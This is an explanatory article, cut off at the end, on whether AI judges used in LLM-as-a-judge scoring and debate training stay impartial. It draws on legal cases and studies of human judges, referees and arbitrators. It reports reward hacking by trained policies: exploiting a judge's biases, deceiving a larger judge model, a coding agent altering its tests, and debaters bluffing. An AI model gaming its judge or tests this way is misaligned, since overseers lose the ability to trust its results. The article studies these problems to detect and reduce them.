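# Impartiality of AI judges and debate adjudicators trained on incentives

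## What does an AI judge do, and how does training involve it?

An AI judge is an AI model that reads the work or arguments of one or more parties and returns a verdict or a score. The judge is usually a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text to write text of its own, and the parties are usually language models too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its common name, "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers now use these judges to rank models, decide debates between them, and produce feedback for training new models.

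A judge is impartial if its verdict depends only on the merits, not on who the parties are or what the judge gains. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth, meaning the correct answer as known independently of any judge. A judge can be right nine times in ten and still be partial if its errors all favour the same party.

Training can disturb both properties. A developer may train the judge by rewarding certain verdicts, and may also train the parties to win the judge's approval. Tracing a single verdict from the original question to its final use shows where each kind of training affects it.

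### One verdict from start to finish

Zheng and colleagues give a short example in which two models were asked how much Benjamin pays for five science fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. One model, labelled Assistant A, answered $115, and the other, Assistant B, answered $295. The correct total is $280.

The judge was GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In the prompt, the researchers told it to "act as an impartial judge" and to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth. They also told it to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. It had to explain its judgment first, then end with a code for A, B or a tie. The question and the two answers came after these instructions, between markers.

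GPT-4 correctly calculated the three subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but then gave their sum as $295, which was B's answer, and chose B as the winner. When it solved the same problem without seeing any answers, it got $280. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the answers it was shown had misled it. They tested the judge on ten math questions, presenting the answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. When they added a reference solution to the prompt, that fell to 3 of 20.

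Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, and its arithmetic is now only of historical interest. The procedure has changed less. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a prompt template from the 2023 study is still the standard one for judges that write out their verdicts on RewardBench, a leaderboard that ranks models by how well they judge. A prompt for scoring answers during training, in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), again includes an instruction to be an "impartial judge" and warnings against position bias and length bias. Such an instruction is only more text in the judge's input, so researchers have to measure whether it has the intended effect.

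The bookshop verdict was inaccurate, but nothing in it suggests that GPT-4 favoured B for being B. It shows that what a party writes can move a judge away from the verdict it would have reached alone, and a party under training can learn to use this.

### From verdict to score, and from verdict to reward

To get a benchmark score, a developer repeats this procedure over a fixed set of questions and counts how often each model wins. The judge can instead grade answers one at a time, say from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. A mistaken verdict in a benchmark ranks a model too high or too low but doesn't change the model itself.

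An AI judge's verdicts can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A developer has a model, called the policy, attempt a task many times and gives each attempt a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, so that highly rewarded kinds of attempt become more frequent. "Incentive" here means only this pressure towards rewarded behaviour, and does not imply that the policy wants anything.

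Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a common algorithm of this type, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt (eight, in their runs), and the judge scores each one. The algorithm then turns each reward *r*ᵢ into an advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

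If a judge scores a group of four answers 4, 6, 6 and 8, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. The best answer therefore gets an advantage of about +1.4, the worst about −1.4, and the middle two get zero. Training makes answers like the best one more likely and answers like the worst one less likely. If the judge had given all four the same score, every advantage would be zero and the group would give no training signal.

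The form of the verdict therefore matters. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares judges that return true or false with judges that return a rating from 0 to 10, with the rest of the set-up held fixed. Ratings led to the better-performing policy in 10 of 16 matched comparisons, and in seven of eight with the more capable judge. They also produced fewer ties, so more groups provided a training signal. Liu and colleagues made the reward finer still by using the judge's expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. A judge that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 gives a reward of 7.4. Finer scores help training, but a bias too small to change a true-or-false verdict can still influence the policy through them.

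When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can check the policy's answer against it and give a reward of 1 or 0 without a judge. This is called a verifiable reward. No such check exists for an essay or advice. Developers can ask people which answers they prefer, but human ratings are slow and expensive, so reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human raters with an AI judge. Liu and colleagues describe human or AI feedback as still the main way to train on tasks whose results nobody can check directly.

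A policy is reward hacking when it raises its reward without doing the intended task any better. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits a judge's errors. In a Google DeepMind study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), rewards from an AI judge kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Verifiable rewards can also be hacked. In a blog post of the same title that accompanies the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent that alters the tests it is supposed to pass.

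### Who speaks, and who gets paid

In the simplest form of RLAIF, the policy presents an answer and argues for it without an opponent, and the judge accepts or rejects it. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy when they use it as a baseline for debate. In a debate, two models argue opposing sides and the judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models through debate in 2018.

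In the version that Kenton and colleagues used, a debater called Alice receives a mathematics problem and writes a solution. A second debater, Bob, reads the problem and the solution and writes a critique. Both may reason at length beforehand, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides eight times independently whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward *r* is the share of the eight votes that go to her, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

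| Protocol | Turns | Rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifiable reward | Alice answers; a program checks the answer | Alice: 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| Consultancy | Alice answers; the judge decides | Alice: *r* |
| Debate, two turns | Alice answers; Bob criticises; the judge decides | Alice: *r*; Bob: 1 − *r* |
| Debate, three turns | Alice answers; Bob criticises; Alice replies; the judge decides | Alice: *r* for each of her turns; Bob: 1 − *r* |

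(Kenton and colleagues also deducted reward for bad formatting and for critiques or replies over a word limit. The table leaves these penalties out.)

The two rewards always add up to 1, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Many papers call the game zero-sum, which is equivalent because subtracting one half from each reward makes the total zero. The rewards are set up this way so that Bob gains from any flaw in Alice's solution that he can get the judge to see, whereas in consultancy nobody has a reason to look for flaws.

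In these experiments, a single policy played both Alice and Bob, under different prompts. Alice chose what to claim, and Bob always responded to her claim. Other experimenters have assigned each debater an answer in advance, so one debater may have to defend a wrong answer.

Both debaters' rewards depend on the verdict, not on the truth. In the table, only the program in the first row uses the correct answer, and the reward in every other row depends on the verdict. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that this may lead Bob to lie, and they compare him to a highly motivated defence attorney. They can allow it because they discard his critiques after training and keep only the policy's ability to write Alice's opening answer. The judge alone must therefore tell sound critiques from bluffs.

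### Incentives on the judge and incentives on the parties

Rewards can shape a verdict through the judge or the parties. These two routes are easy to confuse because both use the same mathematics and often the same algorithm.

Start with the judge. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant method: show the model two answers, let it reason, and pay it 1 if its verdict matches a label that marks the better answer and 0 if it does not. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained a judge at Meta along these lines, and in one variant paid the 1 only if the judge was right with the answers in either order. Liu and colleagues trained judges to reproduce the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on a scale from 0 to 9. If the larger model gave a score *s* and the judge in training gave *ŝ*, the judge's reward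 was

(81 − (*ŝ* − *s*)²) / 81

which is 1 for an exact match, about 0.95 for a score two points off, and 0 for a score nine points off.

Such a reward can make a judge partial because it depends on agreement with the label, even when the label is biased. Suppose the larger model rates confident prose two points too high. A judge that scores these answers correctly then loses a little reward on each one, while a judge that shares the bias loses none. Training can also make a judge partial when the labels are perfect, because the reward depends only on the verdict. A judge that simply picks the longer answer earns full reward whenever that answer is better, and training reinforces the habit along with the correct verdict.

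A judge can also be left untrained. Kenton and colleagues used a publicly available model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and kept its weights unchanged throughout. A fixed judge like this ("frozen" in many papers) gains nothing from any verdict, so it would pass the usual test for a conflict of interest. However, the policy gets thousands of attempts at the same judge, and training keeps whatever works. If the judge tends to favour an authoritative tone, the policy will tend to acquire that tone. Of two equally good answers, the one from the party that has trained on this judge is then more likely to win, so the verdict depends on who is arguing. The judge had this weakness from the start, but training the parties turns an occasional error into a regular one that favours whoever has learned to trigger it.

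Kenton and colleagues compared the two incentives in a side experiment. They held Alice fixed and trained only Bob, with access to the correct answers. In one run they rewarded Bob for classifying Alice's solutions correctly himself, which is an incentive on a judge, and he learned to do it reasonably well. In the other they rewarded him for bringing the fixed judge to the correct verdict, which is an incentive on a party, and he improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to sway, but they did not establish the cause.

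Many real pipelines both train a judge and use it to train another model. Liu and colleagues first trained their judges to match gpt-oss-120b and then trained policies to score well with those judges, so the policies could exploit any bias the judges had picked up in the first stage.

### Why weaker judges supervise stronger models

Brown-Cohen and Kenton's best guess is that developers will use the current generation of AI systems to give the rewards that train the next. One reason is that most valuable work has some part that no program can check, such as whether code is maintainable or research shows taste. Another is that a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far more than a person could read in time to give a reward.

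In that arrangement the judge is older than the policy and probably weaker. Kenton and colleagues built a small version of it, with a judge that could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The policy, a larger Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge, and it reached about 77% when the researchers trained it on verifiable rewards. That gap of about ten percentage points is small compared with the one that worries people who think about supervising superhuman systems. A stronger judge may not solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues report that a policy of only 8 billion parameters found ways to deceive gpt-oss-120b, a judge many times its size.

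Kenton and colleagues could detect judge hacking because they had an answer key to check the verdicts against. Liu and colleagues had no answer key and used gpt-oss-120b as their standard. From its scores, they could identify the policies that had hacked judges which score without reasoning first. Policies that had learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b itself got high scores from it, and the researchers discovered that deception by examining the answers. With an answer key, a developer can see when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. On tasks with no ground truth, a developer can't see this from the reward, because it rises whether the policy is improving or fooling the judge. Kenton and colleagues say their most critical open question is whether the benefits of debate carry over to such tasks.

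## What does it mean for a judge to be impartial?

Whether a judge is impartial depends on the group and the respect in question. The philosopher Bernard Gert includes both in his definition in *Impartiality* (2005). A person is impartial in a respect R towards a group G if and only if what the person does in respect R does not depend on which members of G gain and which lose. A teacher can be impartial towards her students when she grades their exams but partial when she chooses whom to call on in class. For an AI judge, the group is the parties whose work it reads, and the respect is its verdicts.

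### Impartial is not the same as good

Gert thinks impartiality does not require treating like cases alike, though most philosophers define it that way. He imagines a disgruntled baseball umpire who changes the strike zone (the area in which a pitch counts against the batter) every three innings, without caring which team this helps. The umpire is bad at his job, but he is still impartial between the teams. An AI judge whose verdict on the same two answers changes from one run to the next may likewise be unreliable without being partial, as long as the variation favours nobody.

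The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives a similar example, in which a father promises an heirloom to one of his two sons, then tosses a coin to decide which of them gets it. The toss is an impartial procedure, but it ignores the promise. A court that tossed a coin in every case would satisfy Gert's definition, so a judge's verdict must also depend on the merits of the case.

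This condition also rules out a bias that Gert's wording allows. Suppose a judge favours long answers, and model A writes longer answers than model B. The judge would favour B if B's answers were the longer ones, so it is not responding to who gains. Under Gert's definition it is impartial between A and B, yet A wins cases that it should lose. Gert describes two similar umpires, one who prefers high-scoring games and one who prefers low-scoring games, and who call some pitches accordingly. Both are impartial between the teams, but the first is partial towards batters and the second towards pitchers.

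### The third person and the unavoidable bribe

Older writers were more concerned with how anybody could come to judge impartially. Smith begins with eyesight in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). The woods and mountains outside look no bigger than his small window, and he can compare them fairly with the things in his room only by imagining himself about equally far from both. He thinks self-interest distorts judgment in the same way. A man who expects to lose his little finger tomorrow will lie awake tonight, but he will sleep soundly after the destruction of China. To compare his own interests fairly with someone else's, he has to look at both as an outsider with no ties to either person would. Smith calls this imagined outsider the impartial spectator.

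Smith's remedy happens in the judge's own head, so other people have to trust that he has applied it. Hobbes's earlier approach, in *Leviathan* (1651), relies less on trust. In chapter 15 he requires anyone who judges between two people to deal equally with them, because a partial judge deters people from using judges and leaves them to settle their quarrels by war. He then excludes certain people from judging, however honest they may be.

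Hobbes excludes the parties themselves, since "no man is a fit arbitrator in his own cause". He presumes that everyone acts for their own benefit, but argues that even if one party were perfectly fit to judge, equal treatment would mean admitting the other as a judge too, which would leave the dispute unresolved. He also excludes anyone who would get more profit, honour or pleasure from one side's victory than from the other's. He says such a person has taken a bribe, even if an unavoidable one, and nobody can be obliged to trust him. Hobbes reaches this conclusion without requiring evidence that the bribe affected the person's judgment.

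A language model that grades its own answer against a rival's would break the rule against judging one's own cause. A judge whose training reward was higher when one side won would break the rule against taking bribes, even if nobody could find a verdict that the reward had changed.

### Why courts disqualify a judge without proof of bias

The legal rule is older than Hobbes. A Roman imperial decree of 376 forbade people to decide their own cases, and the English jurist Edward Coke gave the rule its familiar form in the seventeenth century. Lawyers still cite it in Latin as *nemo judex in causa sua*, "no one is judge in their own cause."

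Lawyers distinguish three ways in which a judge can fail to be impartial. One is actual bias, where an interest or prejudice influenced the judge. It is hard to prove because the evidence is mostly in the judge's mind.

Imputed bias requires no such evidence. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, had presided over a canal company's case against a landowner before it emerged that he owned shares in the company. Nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him, but the House of Lords held that his interest disqualified him, because no one with a financial interest in the outcome should decide a case.

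Apparent bias covers judges who have no stake in a case but whose position looks wrong from outside. In *R v Sussex Justices* (1924), a motorcyclist, McCarthy, was charged with dangerous driving after an accident. The magistrates' clerk belonged to the firm of solicitors handling a lawsuit against McCarthy over the same accident, and he withdrew with the magistrates while they considered their verdict. They convicted McCarthy and later swore that they had not consulted the clerk. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, believed them but quashed the conviction anyway, because justice "should manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done". He would have let the conviction stand if McCarthy's side had known about the clerk and kept quiet in the hope of an acquittal.

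English courts now bar a judge from sitting if a fair-minded observer would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias, according to Levy's *Judicial Policy, Public Perception, and the Science of Bias*.

Courts have good reasons to act on the interest alone. Nobody could rerun the canal case with a Lord Chancellor who owned no shares, and a judge's sincere denial is weak evidence, since people do not always know what influenced them. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Conceptions of Judicial Impartiality in Theory and Practice* (2021) adds that people who lose a case are more likely to accept the result if they do not doubt the judge's impartiality, which makes decisions cheaper to enforce. Levy says the rule of law itself depends on public confidence.

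Impartiality is easier to test in an AI judge, because a developer can give the same case to the same model a thousand times, change only what the judge stands to gain, and count the verdicts. But a party that has to take the developer's word for the result is still in much the same position as McCarthy, who had only the magistrates' word.

### An open mind, and independence

A judge with no stake in a case still brings opinions to it. The traditional view, which the Commission calls formalist, is that judges should suppress their preconceptions. The more recent view, which it calls dynamic, is that nobody can do this, so judges should learn what their preconceptions are and stay open to persuasion. Writers who take the dynamic view usually distinguish impartiality from neutrality. They consider neutrality impossible because a neutral judge would have no values or preconceptions at all. But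 the Australian judge David Ipp wrote in 2000 that most judges would probably see no difference between impartiality and neutrality.

The Supreme Court of Canada considered what impartiality requires of a judge in *R v RDS* (1997). A trial judge, then the only Black woman on the bench in Nova Scotia, had acquitted a Black teenager accused of assaulting a police officer. She said in her reasons that police officers had been known to mislead courts and that they overreact when dealing with non-white groups, though she did not say this officer had lied. Two of the Supreme Court judges, with two others agreeing, found no reasonable apprehension of bias. They thought she had kept an open mind and used her knowledge of her community to understand the evidence.

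The High Court of Australia dealt with a more routine version of the problem in *Vakauta v Kelly* (1989). A judge who regularly hears injury claims is bound to form opinions about the doctors who keep appearing as expert witnesses. Three of the judges said that such opinions do not in themselves disqualify a judge. An AI judge is in a similar position if it has learned that proofs of a certain type often contain hidden mistakes. It can use that knowledge and remain impartial if it still reads each proof and can find it sound.

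The Commission quotes the legal philosopher William Lucy, who describes a judge's impartiality as an attitude of openness to the claims before the court, without prejudging them. This definition suits a human judge better than a language model, whose attitudes nobody can observe directly. A developer can, however, observe whether a better argument changes the model's verdict.

Independence is also distinct from impartiality. It protects a judge from outside pressure, and the Commission treats it as a means to impartiality. Suppose a company owns both an AI judge and one of the competing models it judges. The company can retrain the judge whenever it dislikes the verdicts, so the judge is not independent, even if every verdict so far has been impartial. Conversely, a judge that is free from outside pressure may still favour one side.

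### Two judges who are right equally often

Impartiality also differs from accuracy. Suppose sides A and B have 100 disputes, and each side is right in 50. Judge X makes five mistakes in A's favour and five in B's, while Judge Y makes ten, all in A's favour. Both judges are 90% accurate, but only Y favours one side.

| | Mistakes for A | Mistakes for B | Cases A wins | Cases B wins | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
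| Judge X | 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| Judge Y | 10 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 90% |

The two judges have the same accuracy score, but B would have good reason to object to Judge Y, because under Judge Y B loses a fifth of the cases it should win, while A loses none of the cases it should win. A judge who made 20 mistakes against each side would be only 60% accurate but would still treat the sides equally.

Partiality can even raise accuracy. Suppose now that A is right in 80 of the 100 disputes. The judge can settle 60 of them on the merits but cannot tell who is right in the other 40, of which A is right in 32. If it tosses a coin in those 40, it can expect to get 20 right, for a total of 80. If it always picks A, it gets 32 right, for a total of 92, but all eight mistakes fall on B, which loses eight of the 20 cases in which it is right. With the coin, each side could expect to lose a fifth of the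 cases in which it is right. A developer who rewards a judge only for correct verdicts, and lets it see who the parties are, therefore rewards it for favoring the party with the better record.

### Three tests for a model

These accounts suggest experiments that a developer can run on an AI judge. None of them is sufficient alone.

In the swap test, the developer shows the judge the same two answers with the parties' names exchanged, and then with the order exchanged. The judge should pick the same answer each time. Because many models' verdicts vary from run to run, the developer has to repeat each version and compare how often each answer wins. Part of this test can be used in training. As described earlier, Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded one of their judges only when it was right in both orders.

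A judge can pass the swap test and still favour a party, because it may recognise a model by its style even when the name is removed. A judge that favours length or an authoritative tone will also pass, because those qualities move with the text. This matters most when one party has trained against the judge, since what it learned is in its writing. A more demanding version of the test has each party argue both sides of every dispute and checks whether wins depend on the party or the side. Even then, a party that wins from both sides may be exploiting the judge or may be better at finding real flaws.

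The **error test** uses disputes with known answers to compare how often the judge rules against A when A is right with how often it rules against B when B is right. The two rates should be equal. In the table, they are 10% and 10% for Judge X, but 0% and 20% for Judge Y.

The comparison should use error rates, not the number of mistakes or wins. If A is right 80 times and B 20 times, a judge that makes five mistakes against each side rules against A in about 6% of the cases where A is right, and against B in 25% of the cases where B is right. The sample also has to be large enough, because a few mistakes can all favour one side by chance. If each mistake were equally likely to favour either side, three mistakes would all favour A one time in eight, and ten would all favour A about one time in a thousand.

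This test can mislead in both directions. A judge that favours A on mathematics and B on history may have equal rates overall, and a judge with no favourite may have unequal rates if A's good cases happen to be harder to follow. Sometimes unequal rates are intended, as in a criminal court, where the burden of proof is meant to make wrongful convictions rarer even though it makes wrongful acquittals more common. The test also needs ground truth, but developers mostly use AI judges on tasks where they have none.

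The **reward test** changes what the judge gains from each verdict while keeping the disputes the same. The developer can tell the judge in its prompt that a win for A will benefit it, or train two copies of the judge, one with an extra reward when A wins and one with an extra reward when B wins, and compare their verdicts. These incentives should not change the verdicts. A reward for being correct is supposed to change them, so the developer should hold that reward constant.

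The prompt version shows only how a judge responds to a description of a reward, which may differ from how a real reward would change its weights. Training two copies of the judge tests that effect more directly but takes more compute. A judge with fixed weights passes easily, even though its earlier training may have left it with a preference. The test also doesn't detect prejudice unrelated to the reward.

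A judge that decides by coin toss passes all three tests. It ignores names, order and rewards, and it rules against each side in half the cases that side should win. A developer therefore has to report accuracy alongside the results of these tests.

Most real judges will fail at least one test slightly, so somebody must decide how large a failure is acceptable. The legal scholar Joe McIntyre, whose framework the Australian Law Reform Commission sets out, counts an influence as a prohibited threat to impartiality if it can affect the decision, does so in a way that departs from proper judging, and is not made acceptable by the purpose of judging. He allows courts to tolerate an influence that is too small to matter or that they cannot acceptably remove. A small preference for the first answer might be tolerable in a single verdict, but the case for tolerating it is weaker in training, where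 a policy can learn to exploit it.

### Who chooses what counts as merit?

This assumes that the merits are already settled, and a critic can object that settling them is itself partial. If a developer's instructions reward brevity, terse models will win more often, however careful the judge is. John Stuart Mill wrote that impartiality means being influenced only by the considerations that ought to influence the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this seems circular, since it does not specify which considerations those are.

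Gert accepts something close to the objection. He argues that impartiality always presupposes a group, so it makes no sense to look for an impartial way to choose the group towards which morality requires impartiality. The legal scholar Stephen Parker, whom the Commission quotes, says that most judges are and must be biased at one level, because they have to uphold the values in their society's laws.

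The usual reply is that impartiality concerns how a judge applies a standard, and that choosing the standard is a separate task. The philosopher Brad Hooker, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, likewise separates impartiality in applying rules from impartiality in justifying behaviour. On this view, a judge is impartial relative to a standard that both parties can know in advance. Advance notice stops the judge from seeing who is likely to win and then choosing the standard accordingly. It also lets each party prepare, or object before the dispute begins.

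Impartial judges can disagree. Gert remarks that if impartiality required agreement, every split decision of the United States Supreme Court would mean that at least one well-informed justice was partial. Impartial people can rank harms differently, and two AI judges can weigh clarity against completeness differently without either being partial.

The reply is sound but limited, because a public standard can still be bad. A judge could easily announce a rule that the party with the longer name wins, and apply it impartially. Lucy gives a much graver example, arguing that openness to legal claims would have been worth little or nothing in the courts of the Third Reich. Whoever sets an AI judge's standard therefore needs to justify it on grounds other than the judge's impartiality.

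An AI judge has a written standard in its prompt and learned tendencies that determine what it actually rewards. Both parties can read the prompt, but only a party that has trained against the judge has had the chance to learn those tendencies. The condition that both sides know the standard in advance can therefore fail even when the developer has published the full written standard. Kenton and colleagues avoided this inequality by having one policy play both debaters. Neither side then has private knowledge of the judge, though both can still learn to win on something other than the written standard.

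## What do incentives do to human judges, arbitrators and referees?

Researchers cannot rerun a human judge's case with a different reward, so they look for situations in which elections, crowds or customers change what a judge stands to gain while the cases stay much the same. The best-known source on the crudest incentive, a fee paid only for one particular verdict, is a court ruling rather than a measurement.

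### A fee for every conviction

In the early 1920s the mayor of North College Hill, an Ohio village of 1,104 people, tried alcohol cases without a jury. State law let him hear cases from anywhere in Hamilton County, which includes Cincinnati and had more than half a million people. He collected a fee from each defendant he convicted and nothing from those he acquitted. When he fined a man named Tumey $100 for possessing liquor, he earned $12. From May to December 1923 these fees added $696.35 to his salary. The village took a share of the fines. When most of its voters petitioned against the arrangement, the mayor said he would keep the "Liquor Court" going if the village needed the money.

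In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Chief Justice Taft granted that $12 would not sway some mayors, but held that a procedure denies due process if it might tempt an ordinary person acting as judge to convict on too little evidence. The opinion does not compare conviction rates under fees and under salaries, so it doesn't show how much fees affected convictions.

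Two later U.S. Supreme Court cases show which financial incentives disqualify a judge. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the Court upheld a conviction by a mayor who was paid from a fund that came partly from fines, but whose salary was the same whether he convicted or acquitted. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the Court ruled against a system in which the mayor was responsible for the village's finances and his court supplied a substantial part of the village's funds.

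An AI judge that gets a higher reward when one side wins is like the mayor in *Tumey*. Taft accepted that some mayors would not let the fee affect their judgment, but an AI judge cannot ignore its reward in this way, because training changes its weights in whatever direction raises the reward. A judge whose weights are fixed is more like the salaried mayor in *Dugan*, unless its owner profits from the verdicts, in which case *Ward* is the closer comparison.

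### Judges before an election

Trial judges stand for re-election in 39 American states. *Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon, 2004) examines 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery that Pennsylvania judges imposed in the 1990s. These judges serve ten-year terms and then face a yes-or-no vote with no opponent. Judges in the same district face that vote in different years, so the researchers could separate the effect of an approaching vote from changes that affected every judge at once. They controlled for the recommended sentence, the type of plea and the defendant's characteristics, and in one version also for the judge's identity.

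Huber and Gordon found that judges about to face the voters gave sentences roughly three months longer than judges at the start of a term. The median sentence was about 12 months. Depending on the statistical model, they attribute between 1,818 and 2,705 years of imprisonment to approaching elections. The higher figure is 5.9% of all the prison time in the sample. Both figures assume that judges ignore elections on their first day in office. If judges already feel some pressure then, the true effect is larger.

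Huber and Gordon argue that a judge facing a vote is safer being too harsh than too lenient, even where voters care about both mistakes. Most voters know almost nothing about individual trials. They may hear of a convict who commits another crime after a short sentence, but an excessive sentence attracts little notice because nearly every prisoner claims that his is too long. Before a vote, even the judges whom the researchers rated as most punitive gave longer sentences, by about two and a half months. If judges were simply moving towards local opinion, these judges should have become more lenient.

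Other states do not all show the same pattern. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, collected data from ten states. They confirmed the effect in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, where earlier researchers had found it, but saw very little evidence of it in the other six states that elect judges. The effect was stronger where elections were more competitive, though with so few states this is only suggestive.

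Elections can also change which judges serve without changing how any of them rules. In *Electoral Connection in Court*, judges whose districts had grown more conservative did not adjust their sentencing, and fewer of them won re-election. A developer who discards AI judges with unwelcome verdicts selects among them in the same way, even if each judge's weights stay fixed.

Training has no obvious counterpart to the election calendar, but it does have one to the lopsided feedback. Suppose users complain when an AI judge rejects good work, but nobody notices when it accepts bad work. If a developer retrains the judge on those complaints, it will become more lenient, and complaints will fall while errors rise.

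### Crowds and publicity

Pressure can sway referees without pay or the threat of dismissal. At the end of a football match, the referee has some discretion over how much time to add for stoppages. In *Favoritism Under Social Pressure* (2005), Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast found that referees in Spain added more time when the home team was narrowly behind than when it was narrowly ahead, which favoured the home team. The difference disappeared in matches that were not close, where a few more minutes would hardly matter. They concluded that referees were trying to satisfy the crowd.

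Békés, Borza and Fleck (2024), in *Favoritism under Multiple Sources of Social Pressure*, found the same bias in newer data, with an average difference of 13 seconds between the two situations. Thirteen seconds will seldom decide a match, but the extra time tends to help the same side. The researchers doubt that the crowd is the only cause, because the host club may also pressure the referee.

Either way, the explanation assumes that the referee minds displeasing people. An AI judge does not hear a crowd. It could still learn to favor popular verdicts if the people who rated its verdicts during training preferred them, but then the ratings would be the cause.

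Evidence from basketball suggests that scrutiny doesn't always remove a bias. The National Basketball Association (NBA) assigns referees to games almost arbitrarily, so crews of different races officiate the same players. Price and Wolfers (2010), in *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees*, found that players had more fouls called against them when the crew was of the opposite race. The difference was about 4%, according to BYU News, from Price's university, and no single referee stood out. It was large enough to affect the outcome of an appreciable number of games. Nobody had paid the referees to do this, and Price and Wolfers note that they were constantly monitored and given feedback on their performance.

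The study received wide press coverage in May 2007. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, Pope, Price and Wolfers (2013) examined games that the first study had not included. They found that the bias had continued until the coverage, but they found none in the four years after it. They think the most likely explanation is that individual referees learned of their bias and changed how they made decisions. Time reported that the NBA continued to dispute the original finding.

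The headlines made referees aware of the bias and also threatened their reputations, and a before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the two effects. Still, the bias persisted through years of general monitoring and disappeared only after someone had measured it and published the result. Measurement is just as necessary for an AI judge, but publicity alone will not correct a fixed model, because it does not learn from the coverage. The developer has to change its training or prompt and then measure again. Price and Wolfers chose basketball partly because referees decide in a split second, but an AI judge reads a written case and can start each one afresh, so haste and tiredness are poor explanations for its bias.

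### Arbitrators who need to be chosen

Arbitrators decide disputes privately, outside the courts, and the parties usually help choose them, so an arbitrator who wants more work has a reason to please whoever chooses. If both sides know the arbitrators equally well, this incentive can encourage neutrality, because each side rejects anyone known to favour the other. Economists who studied disputes between unions and employers called the resulting arbitrators "statistically exchangeable", meaning their decisions follow much the same pattern. Robert Gibbons's 1988 model of arbitration concerns a different influence on arbitrators, which is what they can learn about a dispute from the two sides' offers.

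Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied what happens when only one side knows the arbitrators. Their data cover 4,699 disputes between American consumers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. The industry's regulator draws up a random list of arbitrators, typically ten for each seat. Each side strikes out some names, up to four under the rules introduced in 2007, and ranks the rest. The arbitrator with the best combined rank gets the seat. Arbitrators earn nothing unless the parties select them.

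The researchers estimated how generous each arbitrator was, after allowing for the allegations, the financial product, the place, the year and the adviser's record. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 on the median claim of $240,000. In the 536 cases for which the researchers had the full lists, arbitrators who gave below-average awards were roughly 50% more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average awards. If both sides had been equally good at striking names, leaning towards the industry should not have improved an arbitrator's chances of being chosen.

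Experience seems to account for much of this. Brokerage firms go through arbitration repeatedly, and some reportedly keep lists of arbitrators to strike. Consumers whose lawyers specialised in such cases got arbitrators who usually awarded about eight percentage points more than unrepresented consumers' arbitrators did. When the 2007 rules limited strikes, the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

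Arbitrators can also adjust their awards to improve their chances of being picked. In the researchers' model, each arbitrator has a belief about the fair award and dislikes departing from it, but wants the fee. Firms see how each arbitrator leans, but consumers do not. An arbitrator who leans slightly further towards the industry than the others is therefore less likely to be struck by a firm and no more likely to be struck by a consumer, which gives every arbitrator a reason to lean that way. If they cared only about money, they would all end up as friendly to the industry as possible, but their dislike of unfair awards stops them before that point.

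After fitting this model to the data, Egan and colleagues estimated that choosing arbitrators without any input from the parties would raise awards by $60,000 on average. About 60% of the difference comes from the firms' better use of strikes, and 40% from competition shifting the whole pool. Doubling arbitrators' pay would lower the average award by $45,000, because being selected would be worth more to them. The evidence on who gets picked is more direct than the figures for the pool, which depend on the model because nobody observed what the arbitrators would have awarded without the incentive.

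Selection of this kind carries over to AI judges more easily than any of the pressures on referees, because it works even if the judge has no motives. Suppose a company can choose which of ten fixed judges will grade its model in a published comparison, and it has tested all ten while its readers have tested none. If it chooses the judge that scores its model highest, the published verdict will be partial even though no reward changed that judge's weights. If the judges' makers also earn money each time somebody uses their judge, they have the same reason as arbitrators to make it favor the companies that do the choosing.

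### When a judge has to look fair

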